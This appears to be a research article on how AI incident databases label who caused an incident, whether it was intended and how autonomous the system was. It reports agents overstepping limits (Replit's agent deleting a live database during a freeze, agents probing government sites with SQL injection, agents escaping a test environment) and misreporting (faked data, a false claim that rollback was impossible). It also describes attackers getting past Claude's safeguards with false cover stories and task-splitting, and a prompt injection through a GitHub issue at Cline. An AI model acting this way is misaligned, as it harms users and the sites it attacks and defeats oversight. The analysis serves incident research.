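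The yearly trend for humans also runs opposite to the change in the AIID's totals, where the "human" share dropped from 43% to 28%. Both can be true because the tracker compares incidents from different years using one set of labels, whereas the two AIID totals come from different sets of labels on largely the same incidents. The tracker is therefore the better guide to change over time. But the AIID's drop shows how much the results depend on the classifier. A revision of the software moved the "human" share by about 15 points, and a yearly trend would have to be large to stand out against that.

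The two sites also have different shares of intentional harm, about half of all incidents in the tracker and 42% in the AIID. They probably label some of the same incidents differently, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative also gave a figure of 51% for an earlier version of the tracker. Newer records could also contribute to the difference. If half of the tracker's 1,600 incidents are intentional, that is 800 incidents, and the AIID's labelled records would account for 416 of them. About 63% of the remaining 612 or so incidents would then have to be intentional, which is plausible because deepfake scams were common in that period.

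All of these shares are affected by what editors choose to look for. Of the 148 records that Atherton lists for May to July 2026, at least 15 concern Kosovo, and nearly all of those are about fabricated political videos or images. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and searched back through the local press for earlier cases. This is a good way to preserve events that English-language media missed, but a similar search for agents that deleted files would have shifted the shares in the other direction. The same batch includes events from as far back as 2020, so a year's total can keep changing long after the year ends.

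### What the June 2026 validation tested

Machine labels are useful only if they match the labels careful people would assign. Mylius's early spot-checks suggested that for roughly 20% of incidents, the machine's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points, and Mylius asked readers to treat the trends as illustrative. More than a year later, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reported the first structured comparison that covered the causal labels.

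The team picked 10 incidents from the AIID, one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports separately and filled in a survey, using the same criteria as the pipeline and no outside knowledge. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a consensus label for every rating. The team compared eight models with that consensus, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker used at the time. For the causal labels, the team measured the percentage of exact matches.

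The causal taxonomy was the easiest of the five classification tasks. Every model comfortably exceeded the human baseline, which was the rate at which the two reviewers agreed with each other before their discussion. The models did much worse at assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels. Four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict until the team improved the instructions.

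This result makes it unlikely that the labels are just noise, but there are reasons to think the causal labels are less reliable than we would expect from it.

Each of the ten incidents in the sample received three causal ratings, for entity, intent and timing, and the team pooled them into one score out of 30. Timing rarely varies in the AIID, where 97% of labelled records are post-deployment. If all ten sampled incidents were too, anyone who always wrote "post-deployment" would get ten matches. A model that matched the consensus on entity for only 6 incidents and on intent for 7 would then score 23 out of 30, or 77%. The reviewers' baseline benefits from timing in the same way, so this does not explain why the models beat it. However, the pooled score can be high even when agreement is low on entity or intent, the two harder ratings.

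*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped news reports into incidents and tested several models on the same three axes, scoring each axis separately. A language model drafted the reference labels for 2,285 incidents, and two experts reviewed the labels for each incident. Across five set-ups, accuracy was 91 to 94% for timing, 71 to 79% for intent and 65 to 82% for entity.

One of those set-ups, the model Kimi K2 working from written instructions alone, is fairly close to the tracker's method. It scored 69% on entity, 75% on intent and 92% on timing. Pooling the three gives 79%, ten points above the score for entity, the axis that matters most for separating misuse from autonomy. The models and instructions differed from the tracker's, so these figures don't measure its accuracy. They show that entity can be much harder to classify than timing, and that fine-tuning helps, since the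 two models that Zhang and colleagues trained on labelled examples reached 80% and 82% on entity.

**The baseline is lower than it sounds.** The models were compared with the reviewers' consensus, but the baseline is how often the reviewers agreed with each other, which is a harder test. Suppose the two reviewers disagreed on 6 of the 30 causal ratings, then settled three in each reviewer's favour. They would have agreed with each other on 24 ratings, or 80%, but each would have matched the final consensus on 27, or 90%. A model that matched the consensus on 26 would beat the 80% baseline and still be slightly worse than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare the models with each reviewer's own agreement with the consensus.

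**The sample contains few, if any, cases of delegated harm, in which an agent carries out a person's plan.** Choosing incidents by domain guaranteed only two from "malicious actors and misuse", and about two-thirds of the AIID's labelled records in that domain are fraud and scams, often involving deepfakes. Even if both incidents were delegated harm and a model matched the reviewers on both, the result would mean little, because two raters choosing at random between "human" and "AI" would agree on both a quarter of the time. A test of delegated harm would need dozens of such incidents, with separate scores for entity and intent.

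It would also need a better rule. Agreement shows that raters read the instructions the same way, not that the label is useful. If the instructions lead both people and models to write "AI" whenever a system performed the final step, they could agree on every agent-run fraud without recording the fraudster's role. The tracker's classifier in June 2026 was also an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's models did the work in the extortion and espionage campaigns. There is no sign that this affected the labels, but comparing classifiers from different developers on these cases would be easy.

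The team calls the study a pilot and notes that, on tasks with one rating per incident, changing a single label moves the score by ten percentage points. It treats gaps of one or two incidents as noise. The team developed its improved instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test them, and it plans to hold back a separate set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks. It next plans to run a larger study and relabel the full database with a newer model, so the published totals may change again.

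One of the team's ideas for later work is to have a model score how relevant each risk domain is to an incident, instead of picking only one. This scoring would suit the entity axis at least as well. A fraud run through an agent could then score high for both "human" and "AI", and a researcher could find such cases by searching for records with high scores for both.

The tracker's pages currently describe its validation inconsistently. The landing page still has a notice that no systematic validation study has been completed, while the chart pages describe the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. The pilot supports that comparison only loosely, and only for ten incidents. All of these pages also warn that reporting is voluntary, report quality varies, and readers should confirm any trend through further analysis.

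### A separate rating for autonomy

The tracker does have a measure of autonomy, but it is in a part of the site that somebody interested in cause might never open. Since June 2025 the pipeline has assessed every incident for its effect on national security. It rates the impact in five areas:

- physical security and critical infrastructure;
- information warfare and intelligence security;
- sovereignty and government functions;
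- economic and technological security;
- societal stability and human rights.

It also classifies the threat by how imminent and novel it is and how autonomous the AI system was. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact Framework* presents the scheme as a way for different countries to assess the same incident, with one grade for the main target and a note of other nations affected.

The results are very different from the entity totals. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *NatSec Impact*, the number of incidents attributed to a fully autonomous system has fallen every year since 2022, and the large majority of incidents involve systems under human control. Yet more than half of the AIID's labelled records had "AI" as the entity even in May 2025, before the share rose to 71%. Many incidents must therefore have an AI system as their main cause under one scheme and a human in control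 under the other. This conclusion comes from the tracker's own ratings and agrees with the arithmetic about the 127 records.

The decline in fully autonomous incidents is weaker evidence about agents. The figures published alongside it run only to 2024, before the agent-run campaigns of 2025. The framework's introduction also does not define where "fully autonomous" begins, so an agent working unattended on its user's goal could count as either autonomous or human-controlled. The June 2026 validation did not cover the autonomy rating, which was not among the five taxonomies the reviewers used.

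Still, a separate autonomy rating is a better starting point than the entity label for finding delegated harm. Researchers could search for incidents that combine high autonomy with an intentional cause and a malicious actor, then read the reports. The AIID's records don't display the rating, so anyone who works only with the database's MIT labels must rely on the entity label, "AI" or "human".

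## Extortion and espionage campaigns run through an AI agent in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disclosed two hacking campaigns. The operators of both had left much of the work to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Both campaigns are delegated harm because people wanted the stolen data and the agent did much of the stealing. They are easier to study than most such cases because Anthropic could see how the operators used the agent.

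### The extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a cybercriminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole personal and financial records and threatened to expose them unless the victims paid.

The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions that gave the agent the same background in every session. It contained a cover story about authorised security testing, preferred methods, and advice on which targets to put first. Anthropic regards the file as a guide to the criminal's preferences and says the agent still made "both tactical and strategic decisions".

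| Stage | What the criminal decided or supplied | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The goal of turning stolen data into money, the cover story and the preferred methods | Worked from the standing instructions |
| Finding victims | Rules for ranking targets | Scanned thousands of possible entry points and sorted them by country and technology |
| Breaking in | Some access details; a request to disguise malicious programs | Found the important systems, collected passwords, and tried new disguises when earlier ones failed |
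| Taking data | The kinds of records to look for | Decided which data to take and organised it for sale or blackmail |
| Demanding money | The decision to extort | Worked out ransom amounts from the victims' finances and wrote the ransom notes |

The last row describes work well beyond what people usually leave to a tool. The agent tailored its threats to each victim's industry and drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals named in the data. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher.

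Anthropic's wording makes the case harder to label. It writes that the criminal "leveraged Claude Code to create" the ransom notes, and in the next sentence that Claude Code "generated" them. Under the MIT rule, coders follow the way a source presents the cause, so the first sentence supports "human" and the second supports "AI". Elsewhere Anthropic describes the agent as both a consultant and an operator, which are different roles because a consultant's client still has to carry out the advice.

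### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November. It describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

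The operators built a framework that connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools. Claude split each attack into small technical tasks for other instances of Claude, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for real security firms that were testing their clients' defences. This got them past Claude's training against harmful work for long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

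The times in the table come from two worked examples Anthropic gives, one of a break-in and one of a theft from a database.

| Stage | What people decided | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Picked the organisations and supplied the false story | Very little |
| Surveying networks | Directed the agent to begin | Mapped the systems of several targets at once |
| Breaking in | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) | Found weaknesses, wrote and tested attack code, then used it (1–4 hours) |
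| Moving further in | Approved the use of stolen passwords and access to especially sensitive systems | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened |
| Taking data | Approved the final choice of data to remove (5–20 minutes) | Searched the database, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value (2–6 hours) |
| Handing over | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams | Kept detailed notes throughout |

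People kept the main approvals for themselves, but it isn't clear how much control each approval gave them. In the database example, the agent created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the complete results before anybody reviewed its work. A coder who sees "human approval" in a summary might reasonably assume the approval came before those actions.

Anthropic describes the espionage campaign as more autonomous than the extortion campaign, in which it says humans were "very much still in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with its August report, in which the agent made strategic choices about victims and money. The report also includes a simulated session summary in which the criminal has turned off the agent's requests for confirmation.

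One way to reconcile the accounts is that the spies delegated more of the work but less of the decision-making than the extortionist did. The extortionist's agent decided what to steal and how much to demand for keeping it private, whereas the spies made the final decisions about which data to take and keep. Someone classifying the incidents with a single autonomy rating could therefore rank either campaign as the more autonomous.

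### What the 80–90% figure measures

The most quoted claim about the espionage campaign is that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic estimates the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort". These two estimates can be added to make 100% only if tactical work and total effort are the same thing. But Anthropic also describes the human role as strategic supervision, which would not normally count as tactical work.

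Anthropic bases the estimate on the operation's pace, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity, but has not published a calculation. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second, faster than anyone could type. Claude also received far more data than it wrote as text. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining them to a reader.

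This is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence about who made the choices. Anthropic reports that the automated framework around Claude used "orchestration logic" to track the state of each attack and move it from one phase to the next. To the extent that the operators had written those rules in advance, some of the apparently independent steps followed a human plan.

The share also depends on what a coder counts. In the break-in example, people spent 2 to 10 minutes and the agent 1 to 4 hours, so the human share of the time lies between these limits:

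- lowest: 2 ÷ (2 + 240) = 0.8%
- highest: 10 ÷ (10 + 60) = 14%

In the database example, people accounted for 1.4 to 14% of the time spent. Measured by time, the AI did between 86 and 99% of the work in these examples. But people made nearly all the major decisions. They chose the targets, approved the attacks, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what to take.

Every version of the figure omits some human work. Anthropic can see only how people used Claude, so its data would not fully capture the time spent building the framework or choosing victims. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work. The operators therefore had to check its results, and could have done much of that checking outside Claude. A count of operations would also include the agent's useless ones.

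Outsiders doubted Anthropic's account for other reasons. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes the security expert Kevin Beaumont, who objected that Anthropic had released no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Beaumont also expected existing defences to catch the open-source tools the attackers used. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the account "marketing guff". Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical details.

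Beaumont's complaint about missing evidence is the most relevant one for coders. Without that evidence, an outside investigator can't match a break-in to the campaign and check what the agent did. Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations and the authorities, so some outsiders may hold evidence, but the public record relies on the company's own account. The point about familiar tools matters less. Anthropic agrees that the attackers relied mainly on standard software, but an agent can operate such software without much human help.

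None of these critics offered their own figure, so their doubts are a reason to widen the range, not to replace 80–90% with a lower number. The security company CrowdStrike quotes Anthropic's sentence in *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* and calls the figure "astounding", but repeating the figure adds no evidence that would narrow the range.

Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports that CrowdStrike documented several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents "make decisions and execute commands". These later cases make it difficult to defend a blanket claim that AI cannot run much of an attack, but they can't confirm how humans and AI divided the work in an operation from September 2025.

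### What a coder can take from a developer's account

The dispute affects some labels much more than others. If a coder defines the main cause as whoever wanted the harm, the espionage campaign is "human" whether the AI did 30% of the work or 95%. If the coder defines it as whoever did most of the work, the label depends on an estimate that only Anthropic can check. The AI's estimated share is 80%, which could be almost 30 points too high without changing the label. But counting major decisions instead of hours would be enough to change the label.

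Coders are better off recording the facts behind the percentage, because they need those facts to rate autonomy. Anthropic names the points where people stepped in and gives examples of how long the agent worked between them. These details also come from the company, but they are specific enough for a victim or an investigator to contradict.

The source also affects the choice between "human" and "AI". Both accounts come from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse, so they present a person as the culprit and Claude as manipulated. Anthropic has reason to prefer that description, because it puts more blame on the attacker than on the model that accepted a false story. It also has a commercial reason to emphasise how capable the agent was, and it argues in the same report that defenders need these abilities. The evidence of a human plan in these two cases is strong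 enough to support the "human" label without Anthropic's framing, but that may not be true of an incident in which the user denies asking for the harm.

### How the database codes the two campaigns

The AI Incident Database lists the extortion campaign as record 1201 and the espionage campaign as record 1263. Both records have the machine-assigned labels "human" and "intentional". Record 1201 also has the domain "malicious actors and misuse" and the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

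The editors' fields contain more about the agents than these labels do. The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page names the group as a deployer of the system in record 1263. Another deployer entry reads "State-linked operator using autonomous AI-enabled intrusion workflows", which identifies both a person and a high degree of delegation. Claude Code appears among the implicated systems, along with the attackers' framework and open-source testing tools. That list is accurate, but it doesn't show that Claude Code chose many of the steps and ran the scanners listed with it.

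The short description of record 1263 is less reliable. According to the AI Incident Database, the AI reportedly performed every stage from reconnaissance to data extraction "across roughly 30 targets". Anthropic reported only a handful of successful intrusions among the 30 targets, so the agent can't have extracted data from all of them. The description also leaves out the human approvals. A coder who relied on it would overestimate both the damage and the agent's independence.

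The 34 reports attached to the record, including the BleepingComputer article, do not necessarily reflect 34 separate investigations. The later articles could comment on Anthropic's account or question it, but few of their writers could have examined the attacks themselves. A language model that reads all the reports will encounter the 80–90% claim many times and would need instructions to count the repetitions as one piece of evidence.

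### Three schemes under one label

Record 1201 has a different problem. It covers all of Anthropic's August report, which contains ten case studies, rather than a single operation. The record's description names three of them: the extortion campaign, a scheme in which North Korean operatives fraudulently obtained remote jobs, and the sale of ransomware that a criminal had developed with AI.

| Scheme | What people did | What the AI did | How far they delegated the harm |
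|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | Set the goal and supplied methods | Broke in, selected data and prepared the ransom demands | Most of the way, including some strategic choices |
| North Korean job fraud | Obtained the jobs and kept up the deception | Helped with programming and professional communication | Partly: AI did much of the job, but people held it under false pretences |
| Ransomware sales | Commissioned the software and sold it to other criminals | Helped to create the software | Hardly at all: the buyers still had to carry out the attacks |

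The job fraud shows that measuring delegation by the share of work can mislead. Anthropic found that 61% of the operatives' activity with Claude was web interface development and another 26% was other programming. The operatives seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude, so its share of the technical work may have been as high as in the espionage campaign. But the programming was harmless in itself, and the harm came from who held the jobs and where the wages went. Anthropic says the money was meant for North Korea's weapons programmes.

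Splitting the record would allow the job fraud to move from cyberattacks to fraud and scams, where it fits better, and each scheme to have its own autonomy rating. No single rating can describe an agent that set ransoms, an assistant that wrote web pages and a model that helped build a product for sale. The "human" and "intentional" labels would not need to change, because both are defensible for all three schemes.

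Record 1201 in the AI Incident Database lists four kinds of deployer, nine harmed groups and four implicated systems, but it doesn't link each deployer to particular victims or systems. This makes it hard to separate the schemes the record covers. A researcher who searches for North Korean operatives and AI agents would find this record and could easily conclude that an agent had run the job fraud.

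The three schemes would not qualify as one campaign under Atherton and McGregor's guide for editors, because different actors pursued different objectives. The record is from August 2025 and the guide is from 2026, so the editors may have tightened their practice since. The record counts once in the statistics, as does record 1263, which covers a single campaign.

### For and against "human"

The best argument for "human" is that neither campaign would have happened without the people who ran it. They wanted the money or the secrets, and they lied to get the agent's help. Anyone counting misuse needs these records classified as human, because the obvious responses, such as sanctions on a government, target people. The repository's team reasoned similarly about autonomous weapons.

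The false stories strengthen this argument. If a coder chose "AI" for the espionage campaign and judged intent by the goal the operators had given the agent, that goal would be a defensive security test. The theft of secrets is an unexpected outcome of such a test, so the coder would have to choose "unintentional" to be consistent, and a state-backed spying operation would look like an accident. This reading works less well for the extortion campaign, since writing ransom notes is not a plausible part of an authorised test. But the espionage case shows how badly wrong the intent label can be when the coder rules out "human".

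The argument against the label "human" is that it covers both a forger who makes one fake video and a criminal whose agent attacks 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic argues that one operator can now have the effect of a whole criminal team, so defenders can no longer judge an attacker's skill or numbers from the complexity of an attack. Statistics that record only "human" could stay flat while agents took over most of the labour of cybercrime.

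The label "human" also leaves out the other parties who might have prevented the harm. Claude accepted the cover stories, and Anthropic detected the spies only after they had broken into several organisations. Anthropic responded to both campaigns by improving its detection tools, but a reader who sees only "human" and "intentional" has no reason to look for a remedy from the developer.

If coders can record only one value for these campaigns, "human" is the better choice. The objections to it are mostly about missing information on the agent's role, and changing the label to "AI" would lose the record of who wanted the harm. The journal version of the MIT taxonomy also allows "other", but choosing it would remove the campaigns from the count of human misuse.

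### A breach of Argentine healthcare organisations in 2026

The AI Incident Database's *Healthcare organizations* page lists record 1796, dated 19 May 2026, in which an attacker reportedly used Claude Code in a "two-agent workflow" to break into at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina. The attacker reportedly stole passwords and medical records from at least one victim, but the number of patients affected is unknown.

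This record covers one operation, which makes it easier to code than record 1201. Its description is also more cautious than that of record 1263, since it attributes the break-ins to the attacker and gives no percentage for the AI's share. But a coder would have little basis for rating autonomy, because the description mentions two agents without explaining how they divided the work, who picked the victims, or whether the attacker approved any of the steps.

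The most noticeable change is in the list of deployers. As of December 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Claude Code* page lists "cybercriminals", "threat actors" and "agentic threat actors" for the Argentine case. The label "agentic threat actors" also appears on record 1782, about attackers who reportedly used an AI security-testing tool to steal data from South Korean financial institutions, but it isn't used for either of the 2025 campaigns.

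The new entry, "agentic threat actors", helps researchers find attacks that people ran through agents, but it is ambiguous. Given how the editors define a deployer, it presumably means people who attack with agents. Someone who reads it in a downloaded spreadsheet could just as easily think it means agents that attack on their own. The older entry on record 1263, "State-linked operator using autonomous AI-enabled intrusion workflows", is clumsy but clearly describes an operator using AI.

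In all three records, the editors list people or groups as deployers and Claude Code as an implicated system. The records therefore show the attacker's role even where they don't show what share of the decisions the agent made.

People who classify incidents may soon have less evidence of which decisions a person made and which the agent made. The extortionist of 2025 left a long file of instructions covering methods and priorities. Two of the four groups in CrowdStrike's October 2026 report used only simple software to connect a language model to its tools, and Geller writes that they still broke into "numerous organizations". If attackers can succeed with shorter instructions, they will leave less of this evidence for investigators.

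According to SiliconANGLE, CrowdStrike's 2026 intrusion total includes automated attacks that earlier editions left out. The total rose by about 4%, compared with 27% the year before. Without the newly included attacks, it would have risen less or might have fallen.

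## Agents that caused harm nobody asked for, or were turned by outsiders

The people behind the extortion and espionage campaigns wanted the harm their agent did, but in other incidents the agent's users did not. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database after he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. In 2026, agents looking up old divorce records attacked the website of Canada's federal archives. The same year, an outsider exploited an agent that the software company Cline had set up to sort bug reports. Anyone labeling the intent in these cases must first decide whose intent to record.

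### The deleted database at Replit

Replit runs a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Lemkin, who founded the business community SaaStr, had been trying the agent for more than a week. According to Hackread's *Replit AI Agent Deletes Sensitive Data Despite Explicit Instructions*, the project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any changes. The agent still ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the Greek Courier (2025).

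The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records that, besides the deletion, the agent reportedly produced fake data and invented test results. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery.

The reports differ on the damage. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry, calls the data loss permanent, which is hard to reconcile with the data's delayed recovery. The headline stored as the AI Incident Database's *Report 5593* says the agent deleted a "codebase" rather than a database.

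Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically. So part of the cause was the setup, which let an agent working on unfinished software reach live data.

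The machine-assigned labels on record 1152 are "AI" and "unintentional", in the subdomain for lack of capability or robustness. They fit the deletion well, because Lemkin wanted a working program and nobody pursuing that goal expects to lose the database. A coder could also defend "human", because people at Replit had decided what the agent could access, but the intent label would stay the same.

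The fake data is harder to label. If the agent invented users to hide the deletion, "intentional" would fit, because the invention was a means to an end. The OECD's monitor presents it that way, as an attempt "to cover up the error", and one headline attached to the record has the agent lying "to cover its tracks". But coding agents often fill unfinished programs with placeholder data, and the false statement about rollback may have been a mistake. Anyone classifying the incident would at least need to know whether the fake data came before the deletion, because in that case it can't have been meant to hide it.

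When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent replied that it had "panicked", according to The Greek Courier. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a convincing confession without reliable access to what produced its earlier actions, and this agent had already been wrong about the rollback.

The AI Incident Database record also assigns roles oddly. It lists both Replit and the Replit agent as developer and deployer, but lists Lemkin only as a harmed party, although Lemkin was using the agent. Later records of the same kind do list users as deployers. Record 1424, in which Claude Code reportedly deleted the live infrastructure, database and snapshots of the education site DataTalks.Club, names Alexey Grigorev as a deployer. Record 1719 lists a Reddit user who lost about 48,000 project files as both deployer and harmed party. A search for users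 in the deployer field would therefore miss Lemkin.

### The attack on Canada's archives

The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) describes findings by Transluce, a San Francisco research lab. On 28 May and 9 June 2026, an AI agent sent the archives' website 899 search queries about divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen (1.4%) carried "attack payloads" that probed the search parameters for weaknesses. The case involved no deletion and, as far as anyone knows, no damage.

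Transluce reported at the same time a basic SQL injection attempt on a US Department of Education website. SQL is the language that many websites use to query their databases. In an injection, the sender enters database commands where the site expects a search term. If the site doesn't filter them out, its database runs the commands and may return information that the search page would have withheld.

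Transluce found no evidence that the attempts on the archives succeeded. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also reported no indication of a breach, but it did so only one day after Transluce alerted the government and more than three months after the requests. That is reassuring, but it is not the result of a full investigation.

Nobody has publicly identified who set the task. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that, in the American case, agents made more than 200,000 requests for school statistics on 17 June, and that the data they sought seemed to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for research agents. If the search for divorce records also came from a test question, the "user" may have been a developer's automated test, with no person watching.

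The agents' identity is also uncertain. Transluce finds the attempts consistent with other activity attributed to OpenAI but does not confidently attribute them to the company. The AI Incident Database's *Targets of autonomous AI-enabled intrusion operations* page describes the attribution as unconfirmed but still lists "OpenAI AI agents" among the systems implicated in record 1731. The same page summarises a similar case with firmer attribution. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks on an Australian Medicare statistics site, and OpenAI notified the Australian government. The similarity makes OpenAI a plausible source of the Canadian requests, but it is weak evidence because several companies build research agents.

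"AI" is the obvious entity label for record 1731. The intent label depends on whose goal the coder uses:

- The person or program that set the task wanted historical records. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites*, describes the agents as trying to access public data. An attack on the website is not an expected outcome of that goal, so the label is "unintentional".
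- The agent was pursuing the same task, and the payloads were a way of getting at the data. An injection isn't a typing error, because it only works if the sender composes the text so that a database will run it. Unauthorised access is the expected outcome of such a request, so the label is "intentional".

Two coders could agree on every fact here and still choose opposite labels without breaking the MIT definition.

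Both readings rest on inference. The first assumes that nobody told the agent to attack the site. This is likely, since few people would want to hack an archive for century-old divorce records, but no published prompt confirms it. The second assumes that the payloads were meant to fetch the records. Transluce was more cautious about the American case, where strange inputs appeared up to 40 seconds before the injection. Its researchers said the purpose of those inputs was unclear without more context about the agents and their goals.

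An attack that nobody requested can be wrongly counted as misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The entry in the OECD's monitor, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), attributes the unauthorised access to the system's "malfunction and misuse" but describes an agent that acted autonomously. A researcher who counted misuse cases by searching for the word "misuse" would therefore include one with no human attacker.

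### The hijacked agent at Cline

Cline makes a coding agent that programmers download from npm, a public registry of software packages. In December 2025 it connected Anthropic's Claude to its page on GitHub, the site where it publishes its code, to sort the bug reports and requests that users post there as "issues". According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude would then read it with the ability to run commands. Cline explains how an attacker could use this:

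1. The attacker opens an issue whose title contains instructions, and Claude runs them as commands.
2. The commands flood a storage area that several of Cline's automated processes share, pushing out the genuine files, and put altered files in their place.
3. The process that prepares Cline's nightly releases loads the altered files. This runs the attacker's code where it can read the credentials for publishing Cline's software.
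4. The attacker publishes a package under Cline's name.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until Khan went public 39 days later, then removed the agent within half an hour. While replacing its credentials, however, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of the software.

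The agent had made it possible to obtain the credentials, but it didn't publish anything and had been gone for eight days when the package appeared. A summary such as "hijacked AI agent releases rogue software" would wrongly attribute the release to the agent.

The harm was small. The package installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on users' computers without their consent, and Cline replaced the package after about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code and no access to user data. The security company Socket, in a report attached to the record in the AI Incident Database, said the software was downloaded around 90,000 times a week. At an even rate, that would be about 4,300 downloads in eight hours, though some may have been of other versions.

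The outsider's identity remains unknown. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces the attack to a GitHub account called "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the first "i", and guesses that its owner wanted to prove the attack would work. Even if that is right, the outsider intended the package to be published. The newsletter's title refers to three pieces of software but omits the outsider, the only party who had that intention.

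Record 1680 has no MIT labels to compare. "Human" and "intentional" fit it best, because a person deliberately made and published the unauthorised package. But "human" could also refer to Cline's staff, who gave the agent too much access, left a warning unanswered and deleted the wrong token. The MIT definition of a human cause includes mistakes, so a coder thinking of the staff would write "human" and "unintentional".

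This is the same three-party problem as in the invented invoice fraud. The user and the outsider have conflicting aims, but both are human, so the entity label doesn't distinguish them. The database's role fields don't resolve this either, because they list both Cline and "threat actors" as deployers, and Cline again as a harmed party. If somebody later adds "human" and "intentional" to that record, a reader of the spreadsheet could conclude that Cline attacked its own customers.

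The extortion campaign is also classified as "human" and "intentional", but the remedies for the two cases differ. Anthropic could ban the extortionist's account because the user was the attacker, but banning the user in the Cline case would have punished the victim.

| Case | Whose goal the coder uses | Entity | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit (1152) | Lemkin's: build a program | AI, or human if the coder blames the access Replit gave the agent | Unintentional |
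| Archives (1731) | The task-setter's: obtain old records | AI | Unintentional |
| | The agent's: get the data by a route it found | AI | Intentional |
| Cline (1680) | The outsider's: publish an unauthorised package | Human | Intentional |
| | Cline's: sort the issues | Human for the unsafe setup, or AI for running the planted commands | Unintentional |

### The evidence that would settle the labels

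*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows methods from aviation and other industries where investigators trace a chain of causes instead of picking one. Investigators look for system factors, such as training and built-in instructions; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and any planted text; and "cognitive errors", such as misunderstanding a request. To test these explanations, they need activity logs, documentation of the system or access to it, and information about the tools.

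Applied to the three records, that evidence would answer fairly specific questions.

| Case | What a coder needs to know | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Did the text given to the model still include the freeze? Could the agent tell the live database from a test copy? | The full conversation, the model's input at each step, the command log and the database permissions |
| Archives | Who set the task? Did the instructions allow or forbid probing? What came just before the 13 payloads? | The prompt, the account behind the requests and the agent's written reasoning |
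| Cline | Did the person who hijacked the agent also publish the package? | The text of the issue, the commands Claude ran, and access records from GitHub and npm |

Some answers would change a label. If the prompt in the archives case told the agent to break in, the case would be delegated harm, and the labels "human" and "intentional" would be correct. If Lemkin's freeze was no longer in the text given to the model, the deletion would look like an oversight. If the agent had instead written that it knew about the freeze and would go ahead, a coder judging intent by the agent's goal would have a stronger argument for "intentional". In the Cline case, evidence that the publisher got the token some other way would not change the labels, but it might show that the agent played no part in the incident. The record would then fail the database's but-for test.

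An agent's permissions show what it was able to do and who could have limited it, but broad permissions don't prove that anybody wanted the result.

Journalists rarely get any of this. Ezell and colleagues note that incident databases rely on voluntary, mostly public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. A website's owner can see the requests that reach it but not the prompt behind them. The Replit deletion became public through Lemkin's social media posts, and the news about the archives came from Transluce's report. Cline's account is much more informative than either, probably because software companies often publish technical post-mortems after security failures. It gives the agent's permissions and a dated sequence of mistakes, though not the text of the hostile issue.

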